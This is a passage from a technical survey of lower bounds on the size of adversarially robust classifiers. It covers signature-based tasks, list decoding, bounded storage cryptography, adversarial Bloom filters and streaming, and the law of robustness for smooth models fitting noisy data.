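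With n = 1,000 and a budget of 100 bits, an attacker cannot turn a 1 into a 0, because that requires spoiling all 1,000 copies and 100 changes can affect at most 100 of them. Turning a 0 into a 1 requires forging a signature, which an efficient attacker almost never manages. An unbounded attacker can forge one and write it over a single copy, which fits the budget if the signature has at most 100 bits. This works on every input with label 0, which is half of all inputs. The robust risk is therefore close to 0 against efficient attackers and 1/2 against unbounded ones.

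However, a different classifier closes this gap. Suppose the model outputs 1 only if more than half of the copies are valid. An attacker with a budget of 100 bits can forge or spoil at most 100 of the 1,000 copies, which never changes the majority. This model withstands unbounded attackers too, and it stores nothing. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that a gap for one classifier does not rule out a robust classifier for the same problem. Proving a lower bound on size requires a task on which every short model fails against unbounded attackers.

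### What a gap between attackers implies

Garg and colleagues (2019) also prove a converse: a gap of this kind can exist only if some problems in NP are hard on average. Suppose an efficient learner produces models that efficient attackers fool on at most 10% of inputs and unbounded attackers on 50%. Anyone can turn this learner into a source of puzzles:

1. Draw training data and run the learner to get a model.
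2. Draw a test input together with its label.
3. Ask for a change within the budget that makes the model's answer differ from the label.

Checking a proposed solution is easy, so the puzzles belong to NP. About half of them have a solution, but an efficient algorithm can solve at most 10%, because solving a puzzle amounts to attacking the model.

One can combine 1,000 puzzles into a single puzzle that requires solutions to at least 300 of them. About 500 are solvable, so the combined puzzle almost always has a solution. Suppose an efficient algorithm solved it with probability p. Given a single puzzle, one could put it at a random place among 999 fresh ones and run the algorithm. The algorithm would solve the original puzzle with probability at least 0.3p. This probability cannot exceed 10%, so p is at most 1/3. A standard result shows that requiring solutions to many independent combined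 puzzles at once reduces the chance of success from 1/3 to a negligible amount.

The proof requires that the inputs can be sampled efficiently and that the gap is at least one over a polynomial. It does not produce a one-way function, because that would require generating hard puzzles together with their solutions. Whoever generates a puzzle here does not know its solution. Garg and colleagues leave open whether such a gap implies one-way functions.

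If a short model withstands efficient attackers but only longer models withstand all attackers, then the short model has this kind of gap. The converse therefore implies that, under the same conditions, limiting attackers to efficient ones can reduce the required model size only if NP contains problems that are hard on average.

### A label in two places

The 2022 construction uses a signature in a task with a long key string S. Each input of this signed task has five parts:

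[u], [v], [vk], LEnc(b, σ), [b + ⟨v, S_u⟩].

The label b is a random bit, σ is a signature on b, and vk is the verification key. Each input has a fresh key pair. LEnc is a Reed–Solomon code with n symbols and a rate R below 1/4. S_u is the n bits of the key string that the seed u selects, and v is a random string of n bits. As in the masked task, square brackets stand for an error-correcting code that withstands the attacker's whole budget.

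A model can find b by decoding the signed copy, or by computing ⟨v, S_u⟩ from the key string and subtracting it from the backup copy. The signed copy is enough for unaltered inputs, so accuracy on them requires no stored bits.

A model that stores S can ignore the signed copy and get b from the backup copy, which no permitted attack can destroy. An efficient learner can find S because each training example reveals both b and b + ⟨v, S_u⟩, which gives a linear equation in the bits of S. So about α bits are enough for robustness against every attacker.

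Garg and colleagues first consider a simpler version, in which b and its signature appear unencoded. If an efficient attacker overwrote them, a model without S would detect the change but could not recover b, so it would have to flag the input instead of answering. Encoding the pair keeps the original recoverable, so the model can always answer.

### List decoding

The attacker in the signed task may change (1 − √R)n symbols, which is more than the (1 − R)n/2 that unique decoding of a Reed–Solomon code can correct. The task requires this larger limit because, if the attacker could change at most (1 − R)n/2 symbols, unique decoding would recover b after any attack, and a model of size 0 would be robust against every attacker.

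If the attacker can change more symbols than the usual limit, the received string could have come from more than one codeword. A list decoder returns the messages for all of them. Guruswami and Sudan showed how to do this efficiently for Reed–Solomon codes with up to (1 − √R)n changed symbols, and the list has at most polynomially many entries.

The code of straight lines modulo 11 has n = 8 and k = 2, so R is 1/4. The usual decoder corrects three changes, and the list decoder handles four. The messages (3, 2) and (8, 2) have the codewords

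5, 7, 9, 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 0, 2.

Suppose an attacker starts with the codeword for (3, 2) and replaces the second, third, fifth and eighth symbols with those of the other codeword. The result is

5, 1, 3, 0, 7, 4, 6, 2.

Each line now matches four of the eight values, so no decoder can determine which message was the original, but a list decoder returns both. The list can't include a third line, because two lines share at most one point, so three lines that each matched four values would need at least 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 positions, more than the eight available.

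The decoder does not have to try every line. It looks for a polynomial in two variables that is zero at every received point, where x is the position and y the value. In this example,

(y − 3 − 2x)(y − 8 − 2x)

is zero at all eight points. The decoder can find such a polynomial by solving linear equations, and its factors reveal the two lines.

### A model that stores nothing

For the signed task, Garg and colleagues give a learner that ignores its training data and always outputs the same model. The model recovers vk, runs the list decoder on the signed copy and checks the signature of every pair on the list. It then outputs the bit from a pair with a valid signature.

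The attacker's budget does not exceed the list decoder's limit, so the original pair (b, σ) is always on the list. The model can therefore be wrong only if the list also contains a valid signature on 1 − b.

An efficient attacker who often caused this would break the signature scheme. A forger who has vk and one signed bit could build the rest of the input, run the attacker on it, decode the altered input and read off a signature on the opposite bit. The model's robust risk against every efficient attacker is therefore negligible. (Examples reveal S to the attacker, and some choices of S might contain a hint that helps with forgery, so the scheme has to withstand attackers who have such hints built in.)

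The signature has to fit into the k symbols of the message. The theorem allows inputs much shorter than λ, but the construction as printed generates its keys at security level λ. Short inputs would require a lower security level, such as a small power of λ, at which forgery is still infeasible for an efficient attacker.

### The halfway attack

An unbounded attacker can forge a signature σ′ on 1 − b. It then computes the codeword for (1 − b, σ′) and replaces n/2 randomly chosen symbols of the original codeword with the symbols at the same positions in the new one, as in the example with two lines. This stays within the budget if n/2 < (1 − √R)n, which holds when R is below 1/4.

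For example, a code with n = 200 and k = 18 has a rate of 0.09. Ordinary decoding corrects 91 changes, the halfway attack uses 100, and the budget is 140.

The model's list now contains a valid signature on 0 and a valid signature on 1. Each codeword has supplied a random half of the symbols, so the result doesn't show which codeword was the original. The forged signature must also look genuine, which the attacker can ensure by listing all signing keys that fit vk, choosing one in proportion to the probability that the key generator produces it, and signing with it.

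Only the backup copy can still reveal b, and a model needs the key string to read it. Suppose S is uniformly random and the learner's size is at most α/2. By the two entropy lemmas, S still has more than α/4 bits of min-entropy given the model, except with probability at most 2^(−α/4). The n sampled bits are then close to a string with more than n/5 bits of min-entropy. (The printed proof gives α/5, which can exceed the length of the sample.) By the extraction theorem, ⟨v, S_u⟩ looks like a coin toss to the predictor, so it hides b. The predictor's probability of being right is at most

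1/2 + ½ · 2^(−n/10) + (sampler's error) + 2^(−α/4).

For n = 200, the second term is less than one in two million. The robust risk is therefore close to 1/2, and Garg and colleagues state that it is above 1/3.

Because S is truly random here, the bound holds even when the learner and predictor have unlimited computation. It does not assume that one-way functions exist; only the model of size 0 depends on that assumption. If efficient attackers could forge signatures, they could also carry out the halfway attack, and limiting attackers to efficient computation would not reduce the required model size.

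The attacker needs only enough time to forge one signature per input, not unlimited time. Each input comes with its own keys, so the attacker has to start again for every input.

### Attackers and defenders with fixed budgets

Polynomial time and unlimited time are two extremes. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) instead gives each side a fixed amount of computation, measured in circuit gates. Its rule of thumb is that about T² gates are enough to defend against an attacker with T gates, whenever a defence exists under its assumptions. A circuit with T² gates cannot output more than T² bits, so the resulting model is at most about T² bits.

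Głuch and colleagues also show that if the true rule comes from a collection with a small VC dimension, a defence of polynomial size exists even against unbounded attackers. This is compatible with the bound for the signed task, whose collection contains just one rule and has VC dimension 0, because their setting is different. They let the defender flag suspicious inputs, and they compare the model's answer with the correct label of the input the attacker submits. By that standard, the true rule never makes a mistake, and a learner that always outputs it has size 0. The α/2 bound, like the bound for the mask string, depends on comparing the answer with the label of the original input.

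*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2026) studies defenders who do further work after the attack. In one of its tasks, each input gives the current stage of a long computation and a proof that the stage is genuine, and a correct answer carries the computation further. An attacker can repeatedly feed a published model's answers back to it as new inputs until the computation reaches a stage the model cannot continue from. Half of all inputs are encrypted, so the attacker can submit this stage in encrypted form, and the model cannot recognise it as unusual.

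Under strong cryptographic assumptions, this attack defeats every defence that uses about T computation for training and publishes a model that needs little enough computation to run. A defender who can use roughly √T more computation after seeing the input can continue the computation from the submitted stage, and so withstand even attackers with about T computation.

Extra computation cannot replace stored bits in the signed task, because the bound already allows the predictor unlimited time. Extra data could replace them if the predictor were allowed to draw fresh examples after the attack, as the defender does in another task that Gluch and colleagues describe. The predictor could then collect enough examples to solve for S, and a model of size 0 would withstand unbounded attackers as well. The size bounds assume that the predictor has only the model and the test input.

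### When limiting the attacker saves storage

Limiting the attacker's computation also fails to help in some cases besides the masked task. As Garg and colleagues (2019) recount, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody showed that if the symbols of an input are independent, an efficient attacker can find damaging changes that affect only a vanishing fraction of them. This result does not cover signed inputs, because a signature depends on the message and the key.

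Limiting the attacker to efficient computation would also help in the masked task if the inputs were signed and the model were allowed to flag tampering. This follows from the 2019 construction, although neither paper discusses the combination. A model that stores only the label string P is always right on unaltered inputs. If each input carried a signature on its content, this model could flag any change made by an efficient attacker, and α bits would be enough for robustness.

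The table compares the model sizes for these cases.

| Task | Against unbounded attackers | Against efficient attackers | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked task, efficient learner | more than cβ/log λ bits necessary | more than cβ/log λ bits necessary | Random noise does the damage, and anyone can add it |
| Masked task, unbounded learner | 2λ bits suffice | 2λ bits suffice | A model with both seeds corrects every permitted change |
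| Masked task with signed inputs, efficient learner, flags allowed | α + β bits suffice | α bits suffice | Efficient attackers cannot sign altered content |
| Task with n copies of a signature | 0 bits suffice | 0 bits suffice | A majority vote over the copies withstands every permitted change |
| Signed task, any learner | more than α/2 bits necessary | 0 bits suffice | A damaging change requires a forgery, after which only S reveals the label |

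## Size bounds from storage-limited cryptography

The bounds for truly random strings limit a predictor's storage but not its computing time. Cryptographers have studied the same setting since 1992, when Maurer introduced the bounded storage model. This model offers a second way to prove that a small classifier cannot be robust. Researchers have also used it to prove that some algorithms need more memory when an opponent chooses their inputs.

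### A broadcast too long to record

Suppose a satellite broadcasts a billion random bits, which anyone can receive but nobody can record in full. Two people share a short secret key that tells them which thousand or so positions to read. They compute a few new bits from the bits at those positions and use the new bits to mask a message. An eavesdropper has unlimited computing time and can store any summary of the broadcast that fits in half a billion bits. She doesn't know which positions the key selects, so she can't choose a summary that preserves the bits there.

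*Separating Adaptive Streaming from Oblivious Streaming* (Kaplan, Mansour and colleagues, 2021) states the security requirement in Vadhan's form, which compares two experiments. In the first, the masking bits come from the broadcast and the key. In the second, they are fair coin flips. The eavesdropper sees the masking bits from all earlier rounds, and after the last round she also gets the key. The scheme is secure if she still can hardly tell which experiment she was in. For a broadcast of *a* bits, Vadhan's scheme withstands an eavesdropper who stores *a*/2 bits. Her advantage is at most ε per round, and the key is only O(log(*a*/ε)) bits long.

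The inner-product task has the same structure. The label string P corresponds to the broadcast, the model to the eavesdropper's storage, the seed u in the test input to the key, and the label to a masking bit. The seed arrives only after the learner has fixed the model, just as the eavesdropper gets the key only after the broadcast.

The two people with the key need little memory because they have it before the broadcast starts. But no learner has the test seed in advance, so even an honest model has to store about α bits.

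### A distance measure chosen after training

Information other than the seed can also arrive too late. In *Adversarial Examples and Metrics*, Döttling, Grosse and colleagues (2020) study a learner that doesn't know which changes the attacker will be allowed to make. This uncertainty is realistic for images, because a person may overlook a few altered pixels, a slight shift or a small rotation, and no single distance measure captures all of these.

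Each input in their task consists of n ciphertexts, called features, which all encrypt the same label b under different keys:

Enc(pk₁, b), Enc(pk₂, b), …, Enc(pkₙ, b).

The encryption is public-key, so anyone with the short public key pkᵢ can encrypt, but decrypting requires the secret key skᵢ. Each secret key has ℓ bits, where ℓ is much larger than n or λ.

The distance between x and x′ is a weighted count of the features in which they differ, and the attacker must keep it below 1. Features in a protected set T have weight 1, so the attacker cannot change any of them, while the rest have weight 1/n, so the attacker can change them all at once. Each set T that contains more than half of the features defines one possible distance measure.

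If the learner knows T, it can store one secret key from T and the position of that key. The classifier decrypts that feature, which no permitted attack can alter. If the learner doesn't know T, it can store all n keys and let the classifier take a majority vote, which is always right because most features are intact. The main theorem shows that the second learner cannot save more than half of this storage. The last column uses n = 10,000 and ℓ = 10 billion, the values in the paper's own example:

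| Situation | Model size | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Measure known during training | about ℓ bits suffice | 10 billion bits |
| Measure chosen afterwards | fewer than nℓ/2 bits are too few | 50 trillion bits |
| Measure chosen afterwards | nℓ bits suffice | 100 trillion bits |

Each input has only about 10 million bits in this example. (Döttling and colleagues illustrate the lower bound with n/4 keys and print 2.5 trillion bits, but 2,500 keys of 10 billion bits make 25 trillion.)

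The bound depends on the order of events:

1. The task's designer draws the keys.
2. The learner sees labelled examples and outputs a model.
3. The attacker queries the classifier and chooses T.
4. The attacker receives a fresh input and changes some unprotected features.
5. The classifier answers, using only the model and the altered input.

Döttling and colleagues make the task learnable by attaching a share of the secret keys to every input. They split the keys into blocks of λ bits and use the blocks as the coefficients of a polynomial. Each share gives the polynomial's value at a random point. Enough of these values determine the polynomial, as in a Reed–Solomon code, so an efficient learner can recover every key.

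### Finding out which keys a classifier uses

Döttling and colleagues need an encryption scheme in which an efficient algorithm can extract the entire secret key from any stored hint that lets another efficient algorithm distinguish encryptions of 0 from encryptions of 1. Without this guarantee, long keys wouldn't force a model to be large, because a short summary of a key might be enough for decryption.

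They build such a scheme from a random string of ℓ bits and put a short hash of it in the public key. Decryption requires a string with the right hash. The hash function is collision-resistant, meaning no efficient algorithm can find two strings with the same hash, so the extracted string must be the original one. The scheme is secure under standard assumptions, such as the hardness of solving noisy linear equations.

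The attacker can now find out which keys matter by querying the classifier. To do this, the attacker makes inputs with a known label but encrypts the wrong bit in the first feature. If the classifier's success rate hardly changes, the attacker leaves this feature wrong in all later tests. If the rate does change, the attacker restores the feature and marks it as sensitive. The attacker then tests the remaining features in order in the same way.

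Suppose there are seven features and the model holds the keys to the first three. The classifier takes a majority vote on those three. A wrong bit in feature 1 doesn't change the majority, so it stays wrong. With feature 1 wrong, a wrong bit in feature 2 or 3 would change the majority, so both of these features are sensitive. Features 4 to 7 don't affect the vote, so they stay wrong too. The final test inputs for label 1 therefore have a 1 in features 2 and 3 and a 0 everywhere else, and the classifier still outputs 1. The attacker can make this same input from a genuine input with label 0 by changing features 2 and 3, so it chooses the measure that protects the other five features.

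Feature 1 is protected in this example and the model has its key, but the attacker still fools the classifier. Testing each feature on its own would not have revealed this failure, because no single wrong bit changes a majority of three.

The size bound follows by counting. A classifier that is sensitive to a feature can distinguish encryptions of 0 and 1 under that feature's key, so the whole key can be extracted from the model. If the model is λ bits shorter than the combined length of the keys for its sensitive features, then by the size lemma the chance of extracting them all is at most 2^-λ. The public keys also reveal a little about the secret ones, but they are too short to matter. A model of noticeably fewer than nℓ/2 bits therefore has fewer than n/2 sensitive features, and the attacker can choose a measure that leaves all the sensitive features unprotected.

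A late choice of measure requires so much storage because a key helps only if its feature turns out to be protected, and the keys in a small model may all belong to unprotected features. The theorem requires less storage than the entire training data would take, although Döttling and colleagues conclude that a robust classifier must essentially contain all of it. In their example, all the keys fill 10^14 bits, while the 10^11 training inputs needed to recover them fill about 10^18 bits, most of it ciphertext.

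The theorem does not settle what happens when a classifier stores more than half of the keys but not all of them. With seven features, a classifier that takes a majority vote over five keys still fails after three changes. If the classifier also learned T before answering, four keys would be enough, because any four features would include a protected one.

Letting the classifier flag tampering helped in the signature-based tasks but does not help here. The classifier responds to altered inputs with label 0 in almost the same way as to genuine inputs with label 1, so it would flag both about equally often.

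### What the bound assumes about computing time

Döttling and colleagues take the memory limit from the bounded storage model, but their bound also requires the learner and the classifier to be efficient. A computationally unbounded classifier could withstand every permitted attack by storing only n short public keys. It would encrypt 0 and 1 in every possible way and check which bit produces the ciphertext in the input.

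The attack runs in polynomial time, so limiting the attacker to polynomial time doesn't reduce the required model size. But the attack can still take very long, because the attacker has to estimate each success rate precisely enough to keep the total error over all n tests small. With 10,000 features, λ = 1,000 and a total error of about 0.1, each estimate takes about 10^13 queries by the paper's formula, and the whole attack takes about 10^17. A limit on the number of queries could protect a small classifier in practice, though the theorem doesn't include one.

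### Bloom filters under attack

A Bloom filter saves memory by storing a set approximately. It returns "yes" for every member of the set, but also for a small fraction ε of other elements, and these errors are called false positives. A filter needs at least about n log(1/ε) bits for a set of n elements. For a million elements and an error rate of 1 in 1,024, that is 10 million bits, whereas storing a set of a million 64-bit numbers exactly takes about 45 million.

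The usual error guarantee for a Bloom filter assumes that queries don't depend on earlier answers. *Bloom Filters in Adversarial Environments* (Naor and Yogev, 2014) gives the example of a mail server that uses a filter to store its list of trusted senders. A spammer can send messages to his own account, see which ones get through, and use the results to find other addresses that the filter wrongly accepts.

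In Naor and Yogev's game, the attacker chooses the set, and the filter makes its random choices in secret. The attacker then makes up to t queries, each of which may depend on the previous answers. It wins if it then names a new element that is a false positive. A resilient filter keeps the attacker's chance of winning at or below ε.

A filter needs almost no extra memory to withstand efficient attackers if one-way functions exist. It applies a secret pseudorandom permutation to every element before storing it or looking it up. No efficient attacker can distinguish this permutation from a random rearrangement of all possible elements, so choosing queries cleverly gives hardly any advantage over choosing them at random. The filter grows from m bits to m + λ bits, where λ is the length of the permutation's key, so a 128-bit key adds 128 bits to the 10 million in the example.

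Naor and Yogev also prove the converse, that without one-way functions, no filter that saves a meaningful amount of memory can resist efficient attackers. Without one-way functions, an efficient attacker can invert the function that takes a set, the filter's random choices and a list of queries, and outputs the queries with the filter's answers. The attacker can then find a set and random choices that produce all the answers it has seen.

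The attacker can use the filter's answers to random queries to build its own copy of the filter. By the counting argument that limited the number of examples needed to find P, a copy that matches enough of these answers almost certainly agrees with the real filter on nearly all other elements. The attacker can then search its copy for a false positive without querying the real filter. If the filter's memory does not change during use, the attack needs a number of queries proportional to m/ε₀, where ε₀ = 2^(−m/n) is the smallest error rate that m bits allow. That is about 10 billion queries in the example, ignoring constants. A more complicated attack with about m/ε₀² queries works even if the filter uses randomness to answer or rewrites its memory after each query.

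An unbounded attacker can invert any function, so this attack works whether or not one-way functions exist. Naor and Yogev's construction against unbounded attackers therefore limits the attacker to t queries and uses O(n log(1/ε) + t) bits. It stores a short fingerprint of each element, computed by secret random functions that each produce one bit. To check an element, the filter compares fingerprints bit by bit and stops at the first difference. Two different elements agree on each bit half the time, so a typical comparison uses about two functions.

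Each query starts where the last one stopped, which spreads the work evenly across the ℓ functions. Each function then has to withstand only about t/ℓ queries, so together they need about t bits. Without this rotation, the extra memory would be about t log(1/ε), ten times as much in the example. The construction saves memory only if t is small enough. Protecting the example filter against 100 million queries would take more memory than storing the exact set, which has no false positives and withstands any number of queries.

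The low-memory defence against efficient attackers depends on keeping the filter's memory secret. An attacker who could read the scrambling key could find a false positive by privately testing about 1/ε elements. Robust risk, by contrast, allows for an attacker with full access to the model.

### A streaming problem that needs more memory

A streaming algorithm reads a long sequence one item at a time and updates a running answer, such as the number of different items so far, using far less memory than storing the sequence would take. In the oblivious setting, the sequence is fixed in advance, while in the adaptive setting an opponent chooses each item after seeing the algorithm's previous answers.

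Kaplan and colleagues construct a problem that, for every w, requires at least w bits of memory in the adaptive setting but only O(log² w) in the oblivious one. For w = 1 million, log² w is about 400. However, the length of the sequences must grow in proportion to w^5, which is 10^30 items for this w.

In this problem, the first items in the sequence are data points, each with a short key. The rest of the sequence describes queries, which assign 0 or 1 to every possible point, and the algorithm has to estimate each query's average over the data. The values are masked so that only someone with a point's key can read a query's value at that point. For every point, the sequence contains a long random string followed by one bit, which is the query's value at that point plus a masking bit computed from the string and the point's key.

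An oblivious algorithm can keep a small random sample of the data points with their keys. As each random string passes, it reads the few positions the keys specify, recovers the sampled points' values and averages them. One sample of about log w points is enough for all the queries, and each point and its key take about log w bits.

An adaptive opponent can defeat such a sample. Suppose the algorithm keeps 100 of 100,000 data points. The opponent asks 1,000 queries, each of which assigns 0 or 1 to every data point by coin flip, and notes whether each answer is above or below one half. A sampled point's value is on the same side of one half as the answer about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for any other point. The opponent then asks a final query that assigns 1 to every point that was on the same side more often than not. This query's average is about 99% over the sample but about 50%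 over the full data, so the algorithm's answer is badly wrong.

To extend this to every small-memory algorithm, Kaplan and colleagues draw the data points from a distribution. After reading them, an algorithm with w bits of memory is in one of at most 2^w states. If its random choices and the opponent's strategy are fixed, that state determines all later answers. Since so few sequences of answers are possible, answers that are accurate for the data must also be accurate for the distribution, given enough data points.

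The masking then ensures that the answers depend only on the queries' values at the data points. The algorithm never receives the keys of other points, and in the bounded storage model their masked values look random to it, no matter how long it computes. Steinke and Ullman showed that no method restricted in this way can accurately answer more than about n² adaptive queries about a distribution from n data points. The opponent asks more than that, so the algorithm can answer accurately only if its memory is at least roughly proportional to n.

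Ordinary encryption would have hidden the values only from efficient algorithms. For a second problem, in which the order of the items doesn't matter, Kaplan and colleagues do use ordinary encryption, so their bound for that problem covers only efficient streaming algorithms. They leave open whether an unconditional version exists.

The bound for the first problem is close to the best possible in one respect. General methods can make an oblivious algorithm robust by increasing its memory by roughly the square root of the flip number, the number of times the right answer can change substantially. The flip number here is O(w²), so these methods also need about w bits, ignoring logarithmic factors.

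The roles differ between these results:

| Result | Who holds the secret | Who is short of memory | Does limiting the opponent to efficient computation lower the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded storage model | The two people with the shared key | The eavesdropper | No, the scheme already withstands unlimited computation |
| Döttling and colleagues | The task's designer, though training data reveal the keys to the learner | The classifier | No, the attack is efficient |
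| Naor and Yogev | The Bloom filter | The Bloom filter | Yes, from O(n log(1/ε) + t) bits to m + λ |
| Kaplan and colleagues | The opponent, who has the keys of points outside the data | The streaming algorithm | No, an efficient opponent can generate the queries |

### Robust streaming in 2026

Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that their problem is artificial, and many common streaming problems are much easier to solve robustly. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (Woodruff and Zhou, 2026) surveys the results known by July 2026. If items can only be added, robust algorithms for many standard statistics need little more memory than ordinary ones, because the answer rarely changes much. For example, the length of a vector with whole-number entries can double only about log n times before it reaches its maximum, so the opponent learns little from rounded answers.

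If items can also be removed, the answer may change far more often. The best known algorithms for long sequences of additions and removals are linear sketches, which store a few weighted sums of the data. Woodruff and Zhou report that a robust linear sketch needs memory that grows as a power of n instead of a power of log n. No one yet knows whether nonlinear methods could do better, even for estimating the length of a vector.

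A well-known linear sketch shows the danger of letting an opponent learn its random choices. The sketch multiplies each entry of the vector by a random sign, +1 or −1, and adds the results. It uses the square of this sum to estimate the vector's squared length, and the estimate is correct on average. But an opponent who learns the signs can use them as the vector itself. If the vector has 10,000 entries, its squared length is 10,000, but the estimate is 100 million.

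An opponent who can read the algorithm's memory most closely resembles an attacker who knows the whole model. Estimating the length of a vector against such an opponent generally takes memory proportional to the size of the data. If the opponent is limited to efficient computation, cryptographic methods allow smaller sketches. For a vector of n entries, each at most M in absolute value, a sketch of r numbers can estimate the length to within a factor of M√(n/r). With a million entries of −1, 0 or 1 and a sketch of 10,000 numbers, that factor is 10.

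## Bounds from smoothness and from fitting data

In the tasks described so far, the designer hides a long random string in the data. Ordinary training data also contain random noise, such as measurement errors and wrong labels, that no short rule can describe. A model that fits such data more closely than the true rule does must have stored some of this noise. The law of robustness is a lower bound on the size of such a model when its output can change only gradually as its input changes.

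### The law of robustness

The models here output a real number instead of a label. A model's Lipschitz constant L is its steepest rate of change, so if two inputs are a distance r apart, their outputs differ by at most Lr. An attacker who can move an input by 0.1 can change the output by at most 0.2 if L = 2, but possibly by up to 2 if L = 20, which is enough to turn −1 into 1.

Suppose there are n training examples, with d coordinates per input and labels between −1 and 1. The noise level σ² is the average variance of the label once the input is known. No predictor can have a mean squared error below σ² on new examples, but a model can get below it on the training examples by memorizing their noise. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider models with w adjustable weights. (They write p for this number, but here p remains the number of bits.)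 If the training error is at most σ² − ε, then with high probability

L ≥ constant · (ε/σ) · √(nd/w),

up to logarithmic factors.

About n weights are enough to fit n labels. But w must grow roughly in proportion to nd for L to stay bounded as n and d grow. The MNIST collection of handwritten digits has n = 60,000 training images with d = 784 pixels each, so nd is about 47 million. This figure ignores constants, and applying the law to real images requires further assumptions.

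### Why smooth functions rarely fit noise

The proof depends on a property of the inputs called isoperimetry. A distribution satisfies c-isoperimetry if, for every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant L and every t ≥ 0,

Pr[|f(x) − E f| ≥ t] ≤ 2e^(−dt²/(2cL²)),

where E f is the mean of f. In high dimensions, a smooth function is thus nearly constant over most inputs. Gaussian inputs whose coordinates each have variance 1/d satisfy the condition with c = 1. With d = 784 and L = 2, the chance that f differs from its mean by 1 or more is below 10^-42.

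Now suppose that half of the n labels are 1 and half are −1, assigned at random. Fix a function f before drawing the data. If its mean is at most 0, f must exceed the mean by at least 1 at all n/2 inputs with label 1. If its mean is positive, f must fall at least 1 below it at all n/2 inputs with label −1. The inputs are independent, so in either case

Pr[f fits the data] ≤ (2e^(−d/(2cL²)))^(n/2).

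The probability that some function in a collection of 2^p fits the data is at most 2^p times this bound. A collection that reliably contains a fit must therefore have, up to a negligible correction,

p ≥ (n/2) · (d log e/(2cL²) − 1).

For 60,000 Gaussian inputs with 784 coordinates each, the formula gives these model sizes:

| Lipschitz constant | Bits necessary |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 million |
| 5 | 650,000 |
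| 10 | 140,000 |
| No limit | about 60,000 |

The bound in the last row does not require isoperimetry. A function fixed in advance matches 60,000 random labels with probability about 2^-60,000, so a model needs about 60,000 bits to fit them, however steep its function is.

The factor 2^p comes from the same counting step as in the size lemma, where a p-bit model multiplies the chance of guessing a string correctly by at most 2^p. In this bound, the factor multiplies the chance that a function chosen without the data fits them. Both proofs add up at most 2^p terms, each no larger than the chance being multiplied. Requiring smoothness lowers the chance of a fit, so p has to be larger.

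The extra bits record roughly where the training inputs are. A model can fit the data smoothly by storing all n inputs with their labels, which takes n(d + 1) numbers, and placing a cone over each input, pointing up for label 1 and down for label −1. In the example, the inputs are almost certainly all more than 1 apart, so cones of radius 1/2 do not overlap. This gives L = 2 with 47.1 million stored numbers.

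Bubeck and Sellke also show that projecting the inputs onto fewer dimensions reduces storage but makes the model less smooth. With 100 dimensions instead of 784, the model stores about 6 million numbers. Typical distances between inputs shrink by a factor of about 2.8, so the model's slopes rise by roughly the same factor. Such constructions match the law up to constant and logarithmic factors, as long as at least order log n dimensions remain.

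### Approximate fits and real-valued weights

The full theorem covers models that fit the labels only approximately. Write each label as its expected value given the input plus a noise term zᵢ. Bubeck and Sellke show that a training error of σ² − ε forces the model's outputs to correlate with the noise: except with small probability, the average of f(xᵢ)zᵢ over the data is at least ε/4. For a fixed smooth function, f(xᵢ) varies around its mean by only about L/√d. The noise terms are as likely to push the average up as down, so the average is typically of order L/√(nd). The chance that this variation contributes as much as ε/8 is at most

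2e^(−ε²nd/(10⁴cL²)).

As before, multiplying by the number of functions gives a lower bound on p. The constant 10⁴ makes this bound much weaker at practical sizes than the one for exact fits. With ε = 1/2 and L = 2, it requires only about 420 bits in the Gaussian example, whereas an exact fit needs 60,000 without any smoothness. The theorem shows how the required size grows, but Bubeck and Sellke did not try to optimise the constant.

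The proof extends from finite collections to networks with real-valued weights by rounding the weights. Let W be the diameter of the set of allowed weight settings, and let J be the most the output can change per unit change in the weights. A grid of at most (1 + 60WJ/ε)^w settings then approximates every allowed network with w weights closely enough. Each weight therefore counts as log(1 + 60WJ/ε) bits, or about 27 bits if W = J = 1,000 and ε = 1/2.

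In deep networks J may grow exponentially with the number of layers, so the bits per weight may grow in proportion to the depth. Bubeck and Sellke show that the dependence on depth almost disappears if the product of the layers' largest stretching factors stays polynomial. Their theorem also covers distillation, in which engineers train a large network and then train a small one to imitate it. If the small network uses s of the w available weights, identifying them adds only about log w bits per weight used, so distillation does not avoid the bound unless the original network is exponentially large.

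### What the law assumes

Without noise, the collection might contain a smooth function that is right everywhere, and then no lower bound on the collection's size could hold. The law also does not apply to a learner that stops training when its error reaches the noise level, and Bubeck and Sellke mention such early stopping as a possible way to avoid needing large models.

They also show that the law holds only if the weights are bounded. They divide the sphere into 2^d regions according to the signs of the coordinates. If there are n random inputs and n is at most 2^d/100, most of them have a region to themselves. A three-layer network with one adjustable weight can select any of the 2^(2^d) ways to label the regions with 1 and −1, so with high probability some setting of the weight fits at least three quarters of the random labels. The network's Lipschitz constant is at most of order d^(3/2),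 whereas the law would require about √(nd) for one weight, which is exponentially large in d when n is close to 2^d/100.

This example is consistent with the bound in bits, because a weight that selects one of 2^(2^d) labellings holds 2^d bits, which is more than n. According to Bubeck and Sellke, about n · 2^n randomly chosen labellings would be enough, and selecting one of those takes about n + log n bits. The weights are limited for the same reason that Garg and colleagues exclude infinitely precise numbers.

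For two-layer networks, the limit on weight size may be unnecessary. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj conjectured that a two-layer network with m neurons needs a Lipschitz constant of at least order √(n/m) to fit noisy labels, however large its weights. *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights* (Shmalo, preprint, July 2026) proves this up to a logarithmic factor for networks with ReLU or other piecewise-linear activations. The result covers Gaussian inputs and inputs on a sphere in at least three dimensions.

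The output of such a network is a surface made of flat pieces that meet in creases. Creases in different places cannot cancel each other everywhere, so if the function has Lipschitz constant L, its slope changes by at most 2L at any crease. (On a sphere, the limit also depends on the crease's position.) One can therefore rewrite the function with bounded coefficients, however large the original weights were, and count the possible functions instead of the possible weights. The argument does not apply to smooth activations, for which the conjecture remains partly open.

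Isoperimetry is a stronger restriction, and the factor d depends on it. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) allows any distribution of inputs within a ball of radius 1 and proves only L ≥ constant · ε√(n/w). Under this bound, about n weights might be enough for a smooth fit.

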